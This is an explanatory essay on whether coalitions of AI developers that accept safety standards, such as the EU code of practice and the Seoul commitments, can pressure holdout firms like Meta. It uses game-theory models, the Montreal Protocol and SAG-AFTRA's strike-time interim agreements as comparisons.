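# Can a Coalition of Compliant AI Developers Move a Holdout Industry on Safety?

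## What is a partial safety coalition, and who are the holdouts in AI?

A partial safety coalition is a group of companies that accept a safety standard while some of their competitors do not. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has produced one. Independent experts prepared the voluntary code, and providers of general-purpose AI models have been able to sign it since July 2025. By September 2026, twenty-one companies had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, refused to sign.

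Meta is still bound by the AI Act, the EU's general statute on AI, which applies whether or not a company signs the code. Signing is one way to show compliance with the Act. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since August 2, 2026 the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Signers face less paperwork and have more legal certainty than companies that prove their compliance some other way. Meta gave up those advantages and kept the freedom to choose its own methods.

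Can advantages of that size persuade a holdout to join? The answer matters because laws take years to write, while AI companies release new models every few months. If the willing companies, with help from the industry's buyers and assessors, can put holdouts at a disadvantage, a standard might spread before any law binds everyone. Otherwise, the willing companies bear costs that their rivals avoid.

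### Frontier labs, standards and free riders

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can handle many kinds of tasks. Some companies are hard to classify. Nvidia, for example, earns its money mainly from chips, but it also trains models and has signed some of the same pledges as OpenAI.

A standard is a set of written requirements for a company's behavior, specific enough that an outsider could in principle check whether the company meets them. A requirement to publish the level of capability at which the company would stop deployment qualifies, but "develop AI responsibly" is too vague to check. Much of the effort in AI so far has gone into getting labs to publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous capabilities a lab tests for and what it does when it finds them. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, introduced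 the idea in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with a published framework as of December 2025.

An early adopter accepts a standard before it has to. The signers of the EU code are early adopters of the code but not of the Act, which they have to obey anyway.

A holdout is a firm that refuses the standard, or signs it and does not keep it. A firm can hold out on one standard and lead on another. Meta is the clearest example, because it is the best-known refuser of the European text and reportedly the chief architect of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a short voluntary statement on safety controls for frontier models. President Trump and executives of six companies signed the accord on September 29, 2026. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced the idea to a conversation that Mark Zuckerberg,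 Meta's chief executive, had. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, adds that Zuckerberg also circulated the draft.

A free rider benefits from others' compliance without doing its share. If careful testing at four labs prevents a disaster that would have turned the public against AI companies in general, a fifth lab that tested nothing also escapes the backlash, without spending anything on tests. Free riders and holdouts overlap, but a company that refuses to sign and still runs the same tests as the signers is not a free rider. A company that signs and then skips the tests is one, and it also gets the reputation that comes with signing. Whether a company gains from free riding depends partly on critical mass, the number of members at which staying in the coalition benefits a company more than leaving it.

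### Three ways to reward the willing

An interim agreement is a contract that gives willing firms the proposed terms now, while the main dispute with the others continues. The party that wants the new terms offers it. A union on strike, for instance, can let an employer reopen at once if that employer accepts what the union is demanding of the whole industry. Holdouts stay shut and lose customers to the employer that reopened. Frontier labs face no strike of this kind, so the pressure would have to come from someone else, perhaps a regulator holding up releases or a large customer renegotiating its contracts.

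Certification tiers reward firms with a grade. An assessor, which may be a private auditor or a public agency, examines a firm and assigns it one of several levels of compliance, which the firm can show to customers, insurers and investors. A holdout can keep selling as before, but it can't look as safe as a certified rival. This hurts the holdout only if the people it deals with care about the grade. Having several levels lets a reluctant firm start at the bottom and climb, but it also creates a temptation to make the bottom level very easy.

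Procurement preferences threaten a holdout's sales. A buyer, such as a government ministry or a hospital group, can adopt a rule that favors suppliers who meet a standard or excludes those who do not, and it does not need any AI company's agreement to do so. A holdout that bids for the contract is then at a disadvantage or loses it. The harm to the holdout depends on how much of its revenue comes from such buyers. It also depends on whether the buyer has an alternative, because a buyer will probably waive a rule that excludes the only adequate supplier.

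In each case, someone other than the member firms has to control something the holdout wants. A coalition that has only its members' signed commitments can praise early adopters, but it has little to withhold from holdouts.

### Four kinds of holdout

**The open refuser** declines in public. Meta has done this with the EU code, but it objected to a particular text and overseer, not to safety measures altogether. Under its published safety framework, which METR quotes, Meta will stop development if a model reaches the company's "critical" risk threshold and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. An open refuser is easier to bargain with than most holdouts because the disagreement is public and it might be possible to settle it.

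**The partial signer** accepts only part of the standard. The EU code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the AI Act's transparency and copyright obligations. Because xAI is a coalition member on safety but a holdout on copyright, anyone counting signatories has to decide how to classify it.

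**A signer that does not comply** is harder to spot because it appears on the same list as those that do. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined afterwards. METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks in December 2025, all of them signers, which leaves eight signers that had not published one. The Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, which the UK government had named among the first signers, was one of the eight. Some of the eight may have published since. Others may no longer build models near the frontier, in which case a missing framework matters less. The count also covers only publication. A lab can publish a framework and then ignore it, and finding that out takes evidence from inside the company.

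**The developer outside the coalition's reach** may never have faced a serious request to join. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI are Chinese companies that release models with open weights. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own machines. These companies are hard to pressure because they have a large home market and answer first to a government over which European and American coalitions have little influence. Open weights create a second obstacle. A developer cannot recall the copies it has released, and a customer's threat to stop buying loses much of its force when users can run the model without buying anything.

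Neither obstacle is absolute. The first sixteen Seoul signers included companies from China and the United Arab Emirates, and Mistral AI, a French lab that publishes the weights of many of its models, signed the EU code. EU law also applies to foreign companies that offer models on the European market.

Some absences fit none of these descriptions. Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos and the heads of Microsoft attended the White House lunch where the other executives agreed to the accord, but neither company signed it, Stan reports. Both companies have signed the EU code in full. A company may be missing from a list of signatories because it refused, was delayed or wanted more time for legal review, and readers can't tell which from the list alone.

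### Who belongs to what

Four arrangements matter most for comparing the labs: the EU code and the White House accord, both mentioned above, the Seoul commitments, and the Frontier Model Forum. The Seoul commitments are the 2024 pledge recorded in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which last gained signers in February 2025. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry non-profit with entry requirements. According to its *Membership*, the Forum asks applicants, among other things, to show that their safety reviews may lead them to delay or suspend a model's deployment, and to fund its work for at least three years.

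| Company | EU code (list of September 2026) | Seoul commitments (list of February 2025) | Frontier Model Forum (list of June 2025) | White House accord (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
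| xAI | Safety chapter only | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nvidia | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mistral AI | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Zhipu.ai | No | Yes | No | No |
| Alibaba | No | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No | No |
| Moonshot AI | No | No | No | No |

"No" means only that the company is not on the list. The Forum's column is the most likely to be out of date, because the Forum can admit members at any time.

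Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are the only companies with a "yes" in every column. They are also planning their own safety standards body, without government oversight, and hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. That would be a purer partial coalition than any of the four, since three competitors would be writing a standard before knowing who else will adopt it.

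### What counts as moving a holdout

People who say that a coalition "moved" a company can mean quite different things.

A company can move by signing, which is the easiest change to observe. The four companies that joined the Seoul commitments after the summit moved in this sense. But a company can sign without changing what it does. The White House accord calls for internal controls on models, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, points out that the six signers already followed several of these practices, so on those points signing required nothing new of them.

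Or the company may have changed its conduct, by running a test it used to skip or holding back a model it would have released. This is the change that directly affects safety, but it is much harder to establish, because one has to know what the company would have done without the coalition. If a lab publishes its first safety framework in 2026, pressure from its peers might be the reason. But the lab may instead be obeying California's Senate Bill 53, which requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with such a framework. A company can also change its conduct without signing anything. If Meta adopted every safety measure in the EU code and still refused to sign, the coalition would have gained most of what it wanted.

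Finally, the company may have stopped lobbying against a binding law, or even asked for one. This kind of movement could matter more than another company signing a pledge, because a law can reach firms that no voluntary coalition will ever persuade. It can also conflict with the first kind, since a company that has signed a voluntary pledge can argue that legislation is unnecessary.

The White House accord is consistent with either reading. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the signers accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. Trump, however, told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, treated the job as done (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day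 of accelerating ambition*). The six companies have moved in that they signed the accord, but their signatures don't show whether any of them would now accept a law that it used to fight.

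## When does joining pay while others stay out?

A company that joins a safety coalition pays the full cost of its own precautions but shares the benefit with all its competitors, including free riders. Much of the theory on this problem is about countries or individuals, but it applies fairly well to companies.

Suppose six frontier labs are deciding whether to comply with a safety standard. In this example, the numbers are invented and the units are arbitrary. A lab that complies gives up 10 and makes a serious accident less likely, which is worth 3 to each of the six labs, including itself. A lab that complies alone therefore loses 7. If all six comply, each gains 18 and gives up 10, so it ends up 8 ahead. But any one lab would do better still by quitting while the others continue, because it would save 10 and lose only the 3 it gained from its own compliance.

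### The smallest coalition that pays

*Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) analyzes choices of this kind, where people decide whether to do something and each person's result depends on how many others do it. Few ice hockey players wore helmets at the time. One told *Newsweek* that going without a helmet was foolish, but that he didn't wear one "because the other guys don't." He said that if the league required helmets, everyone would wear them and nobody would mind.

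Schelling used *k* for the size of the smallest group whose members come out ahead when they cooperate and nobody else does. For the six labs, *k* is four. If three labs comply, each receives 9 and gives up 10. If four comply, each receives 12 and gives up 10, which leaves it 2 better off than if nobody had complied. The two labs that stay out also receive 12 but give up nothing, which the members may resent while still being glad they joined.

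Each of the four also has an incentive to leave, even though the coalition is large enough to benefit its members. If one quits and the other three keep complying, its benefits fall from 12 to 9 and its costs fall from 10 to zero, a net gain of 7. The gain from quitting is 7 at every coalition size, so this group has no critical mass (a number of members at which each does better by staying than by leaving).

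How much outsiders matter depends on the kind of cooperation. Schelling compares shipowners who want a lighthouse with whalers who agree to limit their catch. A big enough group of shipowners can share the cost of the lighthouse and profit, however many other ships use it for free. If enough outsiders hunt without limit, though, whalers won't profit from limiting their catch, however many join the agreement.

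AI safety seems to involve some joint efforts that keep their value when others stay out and some that outsiders can undermine. If labs jointly develop a test for dangerous biological knowledge, the test stays useful to them when a new competitor appears. If they hold back a dangerous capability, one outsider that releases it with open weights can undo most of what they achieved. Formal models of an AI race also include a prize for finishing first, which makes staying out even more tempting.

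### Why self-enforcing agreements tend to be small

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) concluded that when many countries share a resource, treaties that no third party can enforce do little better than no treaty at all.

A table published by the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, gives a numerical example of Barrett's model. Ten identical countries can each reduce their pollution. Each unit of reduction by any country is worth 10 to every country, and cutting *q* units costs a country 0.125*q*². A country's net benefit is therefore 10*Q* − 0.125*q*², where *Q* is the total reduction by all ten. Treaty members choose the cuts that maximize their combined net benefit, while each outsider maximizes its own. The treaty is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

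With no treaty, each country cuts 40 units and has a net benefit of 3,800. With three members, each member cuts 120 units and gets 4,600, while each outsider still cuts 40 and gets 6,200. A fourth country would get only 5,600 by joining, so it stays out and the treaty stays at three members. The ten countries' combined benefit rises from 38,000 to 57,200. Full cooperation would raise it to 200,000, so the stable treaty achieves about 12% of the available gain.

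Each of the three members stays because, if it left, the remaining two would cut 80 units each instead of 120, which would hurt the country that left. The threat is believable because the two would choose to cut less anyway. But it is also weak, and in a large treaty it is much too weak to outweigh what a country saves by leaving.

The same reasoning applies to the labs. The gain of 7 from quitting assumed that the others keep complying. Suppose instead that members comply only as long as they benefit as a group. A coalition of four then stays together without any reward, because if one lab leaves, the other three would lose 1 each by continuing, so they stop, and the leaver gets 0 instead of 2. A coalition of five does not stay together, because if one lab leaves, the other four still benefit and continue, and the leaver gets 12 instead of 5.

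If each lab's compliance is worth 6 to every lab instead of 3, two compliers are enough to make a profit, so the stable coalition shrinks from four to two. The six labs then gain a combined 52 out of a possible 156, compared with 32 out of a possible 48 under the original numbers. If compliance is worth only 1.9, it takes all six labs to make a profit, and all six stay in, for a gain of 1.4 each.

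Barrett found that, in these models, agreements attract nearly everyone mainly when there is little to gain from them. Where cooperation would be most valuable, a few members can gain by cooperating even if the others stay out, and the others know this.

Having only a handful of leading companies doesn't guarantee that frontier AI will avoid this problem. In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) found that the number of countries that can sustain full cooperation depends on the problem, ranging from fewer than three to at least 200. According to the FAO text, companies have one advantage over countries, which is that they can sign contracts that a court will enforce. But many countries prohibit cartels, and an agreement among competitors to hold back a product could violate the same laws.

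### Rewards that outsiders cannot share

A coalition can try to change these sums by giving its members something that non-members can't have. Economists call this a club good. The usual example is a swimming pool with a locked gate. Many members can use the pool at once, but the gate keeps everyone else out.

The political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash applied the idea to voluntary environmental programs. When a factory in such a program pollutes less, everybody nearby breathes cleaner air, so the clean air gives no firm a reason to join. Firms can still have a reason to join if they want to use the program's name, because only members may use it and customers or regulators may treat them better for it. On this theory, a program has to make membership valuable enough to attract firms and then check on them, because otherwise they will use the name without doing the work.

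Suppose the six labs form a club of this kind and each member receives a reward of 2 for every other member. The reward could represent the value of pooled incident reports or shared tests, which become more useful as more labs contribute.

| Labs that comply | Each member's payoff, no reward | Each member's payoff, with reward | Each outsider's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0 |
| 1 | −7 | −7 | 3 |
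| 2 | −4 | −2 | 6 |
| 3 | −1 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 13 | 15 |
| 6 | 8 | 18 | – |

To decide whether to leave, a member should compare its own payoff with an outsider's payoff one row up, since the coalition would have one fewer lab without it. In a coalition of four with the reward, a member gets 8 and would get 9 by leaving, so the coalition doesn't hold. In a coalition of five, a member gets 13 and would get 12 by leaving, so it stays. Critical mass is therefore five. Once five labs are in, a sixth would raise its payoff from 15 to 18 by joining.

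In a coalition of four, a member would gain by leaving, but an outsider would also gain by joining, with a payoff of 13 inside and 12 outside. The coalition grows to six if an outsider moves first and dissolves if a member does. So if a contract prevented four labs from leaving for a couple of years, the other two would join voluntarily.

Heal and Kunreuther (2010) call a group like those four a tipping set, meaning that once its members switch, switching becomes the best choice for everyone else. Airline security is one case where others' choices matter, since one airline's spending on it is worth more if other airlines spend too. In one of the paper's examples, each of ten players gets 4 points for staying put, or switches and gets one point for every other player who has switched. It takes five switchers to bring the rest along. If staying put earns only 0.5 points, one switcher is enough.

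In another example, the first player gets 0.91 for staying put, the second gets 1.82, and so on up to 9.1 for the tenth. Only the tenth player can move the whole group by switching. If the other nine switch without it, the ninth does better by switching back, then the eighth, until all nine have switched back. But the tenth player will never switch unprompted, because it can get at most 9 by switching. A safety coalition could likewise recruit every company that is easy to persuade, then lose them because it couldn't offer enough to the one company whose switch would move the rest.

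Complying first is also risky. A single lab that complies is down 7 until others follow, and two are down 2 each. In Heal and Kunreuther's simplest example, a first mover loses in the first round and can make up the loss only if the new pattern lasts.

So far each new member has increased the reward for joining, but many commercial advantages shrink as more labs join. Suppose government buyers reserve contracts worth 24 in profit for compliant labs, which split them equally. With three compliant labs, each gets 8, which covers the net compliance cost of 7. A fourth would reduce each share to 6, so it stays out. Similarly, a certificate that impresses customers because few companies have it gives later labs less reason to join than the first ones.

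If members got both the reserved contracts and the pooled information, though, each of the six labs would gain by joining, from the first to the sixth. The contracts would reward the early members while the pool was still small, and the pool would attract the others once each lab's share of the contracts had shrunk.

### What penalties, thresholds and laws change

**Penalties on outsiders** can replace rewards for members. Suppose that instead of receiving a reward, each member raises every outsider's costs by 2, perhaps by persuading a supplier to charge it more. Critical mass is again five. But a reward that someone has to finance would cost 60 for six members, while a penalty costs nothing once everyone has joined, because no outsiders are left to pay it. If a regulator or a dominant customer could impose a flat penalty of 8 on any lab that doesn't comply, critical mass would stop mattering,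 since every lab would rather comply whatever the others did.

**A minimum-participation rule**, or trigger clause, makes the promise binding only when enough labs have made it. If the threshold is six and there is no other reward, a lab that refuses to sign gets nothing, because its refusal releases the other five. All six then have a reason to sign, but a single lab that sees no benefit in the standard can block everyone. The threat to abandon the standard is also doubtful, because if one lab refuses, the other five would still gain 5 each by going ahead without it, and the sixth lab can work that out. A threshold of four is more believable, because three labs would lose money by carrying on, but every lab would rather be one of the two left outside.

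Certification tiers lower the cost of joining. Suppose a basic tier costs 5 and produces half the safety benefit, or 1.5 for every lab. If the reward stays at 2 per fellow member, critical mass falls from five to three. But labs at the full standard then have a reason to switch to the basic tier, since a lab that switches in a coalition of six gets 21.5 instead of 18. To keep them at the full standard, the reward for the upper tier has to be at least 3.5 higher than the reward for the basic one.

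With four members and no reward, a law that made all six labs comply would raise each member's payoff from 2 to 8. Members already comply, so the law would add nothing to their costs while making their rivals comply too. Before the coalition existed, all six labs would have gained from such a law. The coalition preserves its members' interest in legislation, but it gives the two outsiders a reason to oppose it, because their payoffs would fall from 12 to 8.

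### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 used several of these devices at once. Under this treaty, countries phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. Industry used CFCs in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foams, and to clean electronics.

The countries that pressed others to restrict CFCs had already done so themselves. The United States banned CFCs in most aerosol sprays in 1978 and then proposed international controls that would start with aerosols, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997). Canada, Sweden and Norway had taken similar steps at home. The European Community preferred a limit on production capacity. An aerosol ban would have required little of the countries that already had one, though science may also have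 influenced each side's proposal.

Under UNEP's *Article 16*, the treaty would take effect only after at least eleven ratifications, from states that together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's estimated consumption in 1986. The second condition was the important one, because it meant that eleven small countries could not bring the treaty into force, and that a country that ratified early would not be bound while most of the big consumers remained free. A similar clause for AI labs would use their share of computing power or revenue, because counting signatures would give a minor developer the same weight as a market leader.

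Members also penalized countries outside the treaty. From January 1990, they stopped importing the main CFCs, and the related halons used in fire extinguishers, from those countries. By January 1993, they had stopped exporting the chemicals to them too. Members also agreed to ban imports from outsiders of listed products containing these chemicals, such as refrigeration equipment and car air conditioners. A country could avoid the penalties without joining if it showed that it complied fully.

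South Korea's accession is the best evidence that the penalties worked. In 1990 Korean factories made 52% of the ozone-depleting chemicals the country used, up from 36% a year earlier, and Korea could probably have become self-sufficient. But it also exported electronics worth $13.5 billion in 1989, and the treaty allowed for a future ban on goods made with CFCs, even if they no longer contained any. Korea joined in 1992. In 1993 members dropped the idea of the ban because detecting traces of CFCs in finished goods would have cost far more than it was worth. The threat to its electronics exports may therefore have helped persuade Korea to join, even though members never imposed the ban.

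Trade limits were not enough to get most developing countries to join. Apart from Mexico, very few of them joined before 1990, even though the treaty gave them ten extra years to comply. India and China, with nearly 40% of the world's population, said they would join only if they got adequate financial help. The members set up a fund with $160 million for 1991 to 1993, and another $80 million to cover India and China. Membership then rose quickly, to 163 countries by 1997.

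The OECD's explanation is close to Heal and Kunreuther's account of tipping. Each country that joined shrank the market open to those still outside, which gave the next country a stronger reason to join. The fund brought in the two very large countries whose membership took the treaty past critical mass. The OECD concedes that nobody can separate the effect of the trade limits from the effects of the fund, the grace period, public concern and the new technology arriving at the same time.

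The main rival explanation is that substitutes for CFCs were coming anyway, in which case countries may have promised only what they would have done without the treaty. The OECD notes that in October 1986, eleven months before the treaty, DuPont said manufacturers could be selling large quantities of substitutes for the main CFCs within five years if the incentives were right. Sandler and Murdoch, in *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, found that the cuts of the late 1980s were entirely consistent with countries acting on their own, and that differences in national income and tastes explained most of the variation between countries. But Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compared expected emissions with and without cooperation and concluded that the treaty had a real effect.

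Sandler and Murdoch's finding is weaker evidence against the trade limits than it may look, because the limits only began in 1990. It bears on whether the first members did more than they would have done alone, not on whether the treaty later moved the holdouts. On the holdouts, *Why Cooperate?* (Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg, 2003) studied countries' decisions to ratify and rejected free riding as the motive for staying out. That fits the behavior of India and China, which asked for help with the cost.

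There is also evidence that the treaty helped produce the substitutes. Dugoua (2025), in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, found that it increased research on alternatives, contrary to the common story that they were readily available beforehand. An earlier version of the paper compared CFC substitutes with molecules that have similar uses but nothing to do with ozone. Relative to that group, patents on the substitutes rose by 400% after the treaty and scientific articles by 500%.

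If Dugoua is right, the treaty and the substitutes reinforced each other, because the treaty helped to make compliance cheap and cheap compliance made the treaty easier to join. In the six-lab example, if the cost of compliance falls from 10 to 4, the reward of 2 per fellow member is enough to hold a coalition of two together. If it falls below 3, every lab complies for its own sake. A small coalition that can't put much pressure on its rivals might therefore do more good by making safety tests cheaper and giving them away.

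### Paper compliance and the pressure for law

A reward for members also attracts labs that only pretend to comply. In the full coalition with the pooled reward, an honest lab gets 18, while a lab that signs but skips the work gets 25 if it isn't caught. If a caught lab loses only the reward, an honest lab does better only when the chance of being caught is above 70%. Few voluntary programs are likely to catch that many cheats. An additional penalty of 10 would lower the required chance to 35%, but someone would need the authority to impose it.

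The temptation to join without complying grows with the cost of compliance, so it is strongest for the companies that a coalition would most like to change. Critics have accused members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, of doing this. Governments can also fall short of their commitments. By August 1997, only 113 of 161 countries had filed the figures on ozone-depleting chemicals that the Montreal Protocol required for 1995, and smuggling had become serious enough for members to agree on a licensing system for the trade.

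The other worry is that a coalition makes a law less likely. If nobody complies, a law binding all six labs would produce a combined gain of 48. Once four comply voluntarily, the same law would add only 16, so lawmakers with other priorities may decide to delay it, and the two labs outside the coalition will encourage them to do so.

The members may not push for a law that makes the holdout comply, depending on what they get from membership. Suppose five of six labs have joined and each has a payoff of 13, including a reward of 8. If the reward is pooled information, a law that brings in the sixth lab raises everyone's payoff to 18, and the members should lobby for it. If the reward comes from customers who choose members because they look safer than their rivals, a law that makes every lab comply removes it. Each member's payoff would then fall from 13 to 8, so the early adopters would have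 a reason to oppose the law.

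## Did signing the willing first raise labor standards?

SAG-AFTRA, a union of about 160,000 American performers, went on strike against the large film studios and streaming services on July 14, 2023. The two sides disagreed about pay, what actors should earn when a show streams, and the use of AI to copy actors' faces and voices. The studios bargained together through the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP). During the strike, the union offered independent producers the terms the studios had rejected, and its members could work for any producer who accepted them.

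It is a good case for studying early adopters because the public can compare the studios' first offer, the terms the willing producers signed and the terms the studios finally accepted.

### How the actors' interim agreements worked

Many independent producers hire actors on the same union contracts as the studios, so the strike also forced them to stop casting, shooting and even promoting their films. SAG-AFTRA's *Guidance on Interim Agreements* explained how they could start again. A producer applied for an interim agreement for a particular film or series, and the union researched whether the production was truly independent of the struck companies. If it was, the producer could sign the agreement and go back to work.

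The producer signed a 70-page contract consisting of the union's last offer to the AMPTP before the strike. It included an 11% raise in minimum pay in the first year, protections against misuse of AI, and a share of streaming revenue. Producers had to accept all of it. A milder contract would have attracted more of them, but the studios could then have asked for the same milder terms. Because the union held to its last offer, it could argue that if a small producer could afford these terms, Netflix could too.

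Signing early carried little long-term risk. Once the union's members ratified a contract with the studios, its terms would replace the interim ones for any work not yet done, so a producer who had agreed to 11% would not be bound by it if the studios settled for less. But if the members had voted the contract down, early signers would still have had to honor their interim agreements, while other producers went back to the 2020 pay terms (SAG-AFTRA, 2023).

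By mid-August the union had granted more than 200 agreements, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA moves to rein in controversial side deals with independent producers* (2023). The union was checking every applicant, and applications came in faster than staff could process them. On the 57th day of the strike, the union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, told an audience at the Toronto film festival that staff had processed roughly 400 of about 1,200 applications. Screen Daily reported that a British producer there complained that his fully financed project might collapse while he waited for approval.

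### The clause meant to keep studios from buying the films

A studio that couldn't film anything could still buy films made by others. If enough independent films had reached the market, the union members who worked on them would have eased the strike's pressure on the studios.

The streaming revenue share was supposed to prevent this. The union's terms stayed attached to a film when a distributor bought it, so a struck streaming service that bought a signed film during the strike would have had to share revenue with the film's cast, which it was refusing to do for everyone else. In a letter to members, SAG-AFTRA's negotiating committee said this would make such sales "unfeasible" until there was an industry-wide deal. The agreement did not prohibit sales, so a struck service could either buy signed films and concede on revenue sharing or have fewer films to show.

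The Toronto festival, in September, was the first big test. About 50 films were for sale there, and the studios were avoiding those with interim agreements, according to TheWrap's *TIFF Has More Films for Sale Than Ever* (2023). Many sellers had expected this and had kept their films out of the agreement so as not to deter studio buyers. Creative Artists Agency, one of Hollywood's largest talent agencies, did so with the approximately 35 films it had for sale, and Screen Daily (2023) reported that other producers and sales agents did the same.

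They could do so because a film that had finished shooting before the strike needed the agreement only if its actors were going to promote it. Netflix bought two such films, paying $20 million for Richard Linklater's *Hit Man* and $11 million for Anna Kendrick's *Woman of the Hour*, according to TheWrap's *TIFF Market* (2023). The revenue share applied to neither. The clause seems to have kept struck companies from buying the films that carried it, but also to have discouraged producers from signing if their best potential customer was a holdout.

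It also weakened one of the union's arguments. SAG-AFTRA told members that the agreement's benefits included showing that the proposed streaming formula was economically viable and making streaming distribution unfeasible. If no large service bought a signed film, nobody would learn whether a large service could afford the formula. The 11% raise got a better test because producers had to pay it. But a producer who expects to pay a higher rate for one film is agreeing to much less than a studio that signs for nearly three years of production.

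### Objections from inside the unions

Many strikers on the picket lines disliked seeing film stars at work. The actor and writer Sarah Silverman called the work "scabbing" and argued that the films would end up on struck streaming services and make the strike longer. Viola Davis had the union's permission to shoot *G20*, a thriller from the independent company MRC, but the film was to be distributed by Amazon Studios, a struck company. Davis withdrew, saying it would not be appropriate for the production to go ahead during the strike.

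Independence was also hard to define. *The Watchers* kept shooting in Ireland although New Line, owned by Warner Bros. Discovery, was reportedly lined up to distribute it. According to Screen Daily, the film was apparently independent enough because the two sides hadn't yet signed that deal. The union also let the Apple TV+ series *Tehran* continue, citing exceptional legal circumstances.

The Writers Guild of America, which had been on strike since May, offered no interim agreements. Actors who went back to work on a film written under the guild's contract could be helping a production that the writers wanted to stop. After talks between the two unions, SAG-AFTRA announced on August 14 that it would exclude American productions covered by the writers' contract from its interim agreements. Crabtree-Ireland said that 15% to 20% of the projects approved so far had been of this kind. SAG-AFTRA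 called the change "win-win" and said the writers had told it the change would help their strike.

The charge that the agreements prolonged the strike is hard to judge. The union replied that the agreements would shorten it, because the studios would see their competitors working. But on day 57, with hundreds of applications already processed, Crabtree-Ireland said there was no sign that the studios wanted to talk. The studios resumed talks with the actors on October 2, about a week after reaching a deal with the writers. Competitive pressure probably built slowly, because a film that starts shooting in August may not reach an audience until the following year.

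### What the studios accepted in the end

The union suspended the strike on November 9, after 118 days, and its members ratified the contract in December.

| Issue | Studios' position before the strike | Interim agreement | Final contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| First raise in minimum pay | 5% | 11% | 7%, then 4% in July 2024 |
| Streaming | No revenue share | A share of streaming revenue | A bonus for the most-watched shows |
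| AI | Disputed terms of consent | The union's proposed protections | Consent and payment for digital copies of actors, and notice to the union before using wholly synthetic performers |

For an actor whose minimum pay was $1,000 before the strike, the interim agreement raised it to $1,110 at once. The final contract raised it to $1,070 in November 2023 and to about $1,113 the following July, so the actor reached roughly the same pay eight months later. But the July raise was not a result of the strike, since the Directors Guild had already agreed in June 2023, without striking, to raises of 5%, 4% and 3.5% over three years. On general pay, the strike gained actors two percentage points in the first raise, a third of the gap between the studios' 5% offer and the union's 11% demand.

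On streaming, the union gave up its revenue share for a bonus that depends on viewing. A show qualifies if its viewing in the first 90 days is equivalent to at least 20% of the service's domestic subscribers having watched it. The bonus equals the fixed payment actors already receive for streaming. Three-quarters goes to the show's performers and the rest to a fund for other performers.

Negotiators agreed on the clause on synthetic performers only on the last day of talks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A 7% wage increase, new AI protections and other highlights* (2023). Some members thought the AI protections were too weak. About 22% of those who voted rejected the contract, and most members didn't vote, as The New Republic noted. A new four-year contract replaced this one in 2026.

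The writers' strike is the nearest comparison for judging how much the interim agreements contributed. The writers signed no interim agreements, and in September they won a streaming bonus with the same 20% threshold as the actors' bonus, but it paid half of the fixed payment instead of all of it. Their general raise was the standard 5%. The actors did somewhat better on both, but the difference can't be credited to the interim agreements, because the actors also had more famous members and, bargaining second, could build on what the writers had won.

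The agreements did give some actors and crew several months of work, which probably made a long strike easier to bear. They also made it harder for the studios to claim that nobody could run a business on the union's terms. SAG-AFTRA says interim agreements were also a successful tool in 1960, 1980 and 2000. The Los Angeles Times column *Adamant and argumentative, SAG-AFTRA plays new role in Hollywood strikes* recalls that during the 2007 writers' strike, David Letterman's production company accepted the writers' terms and brought its staff back to two late-night shows. These earlier examples are no better as evidence, because in each case the strike itself was also putting pressure on the holdouts.

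### The video-game strike of 2024–25

SAG-AFTRA used the tactic again when it struck the large video-game companies on July 26, 2024, this time mainly over AI. Voice actors and the performers whose movements animate game characters feared that companies would copy them without consent or fair pay.

Within about six weeks, the union had signed contracts covering 80 games, while publishers such as Electronic Arts and the game divisions of Disney and Warner Bros. stayed out, according to ABC News' *Video game performers reach agreement with 80 video games on AI terms*. By the time talks resumed in October, the contracts covered more than 120 games from 49 companies, according to SAG-AFTRA's *Game-Makers Eagerly Sign on to Agreements*. The union said these companies had accepted the same basic AI protections it wanted from the large publishers.

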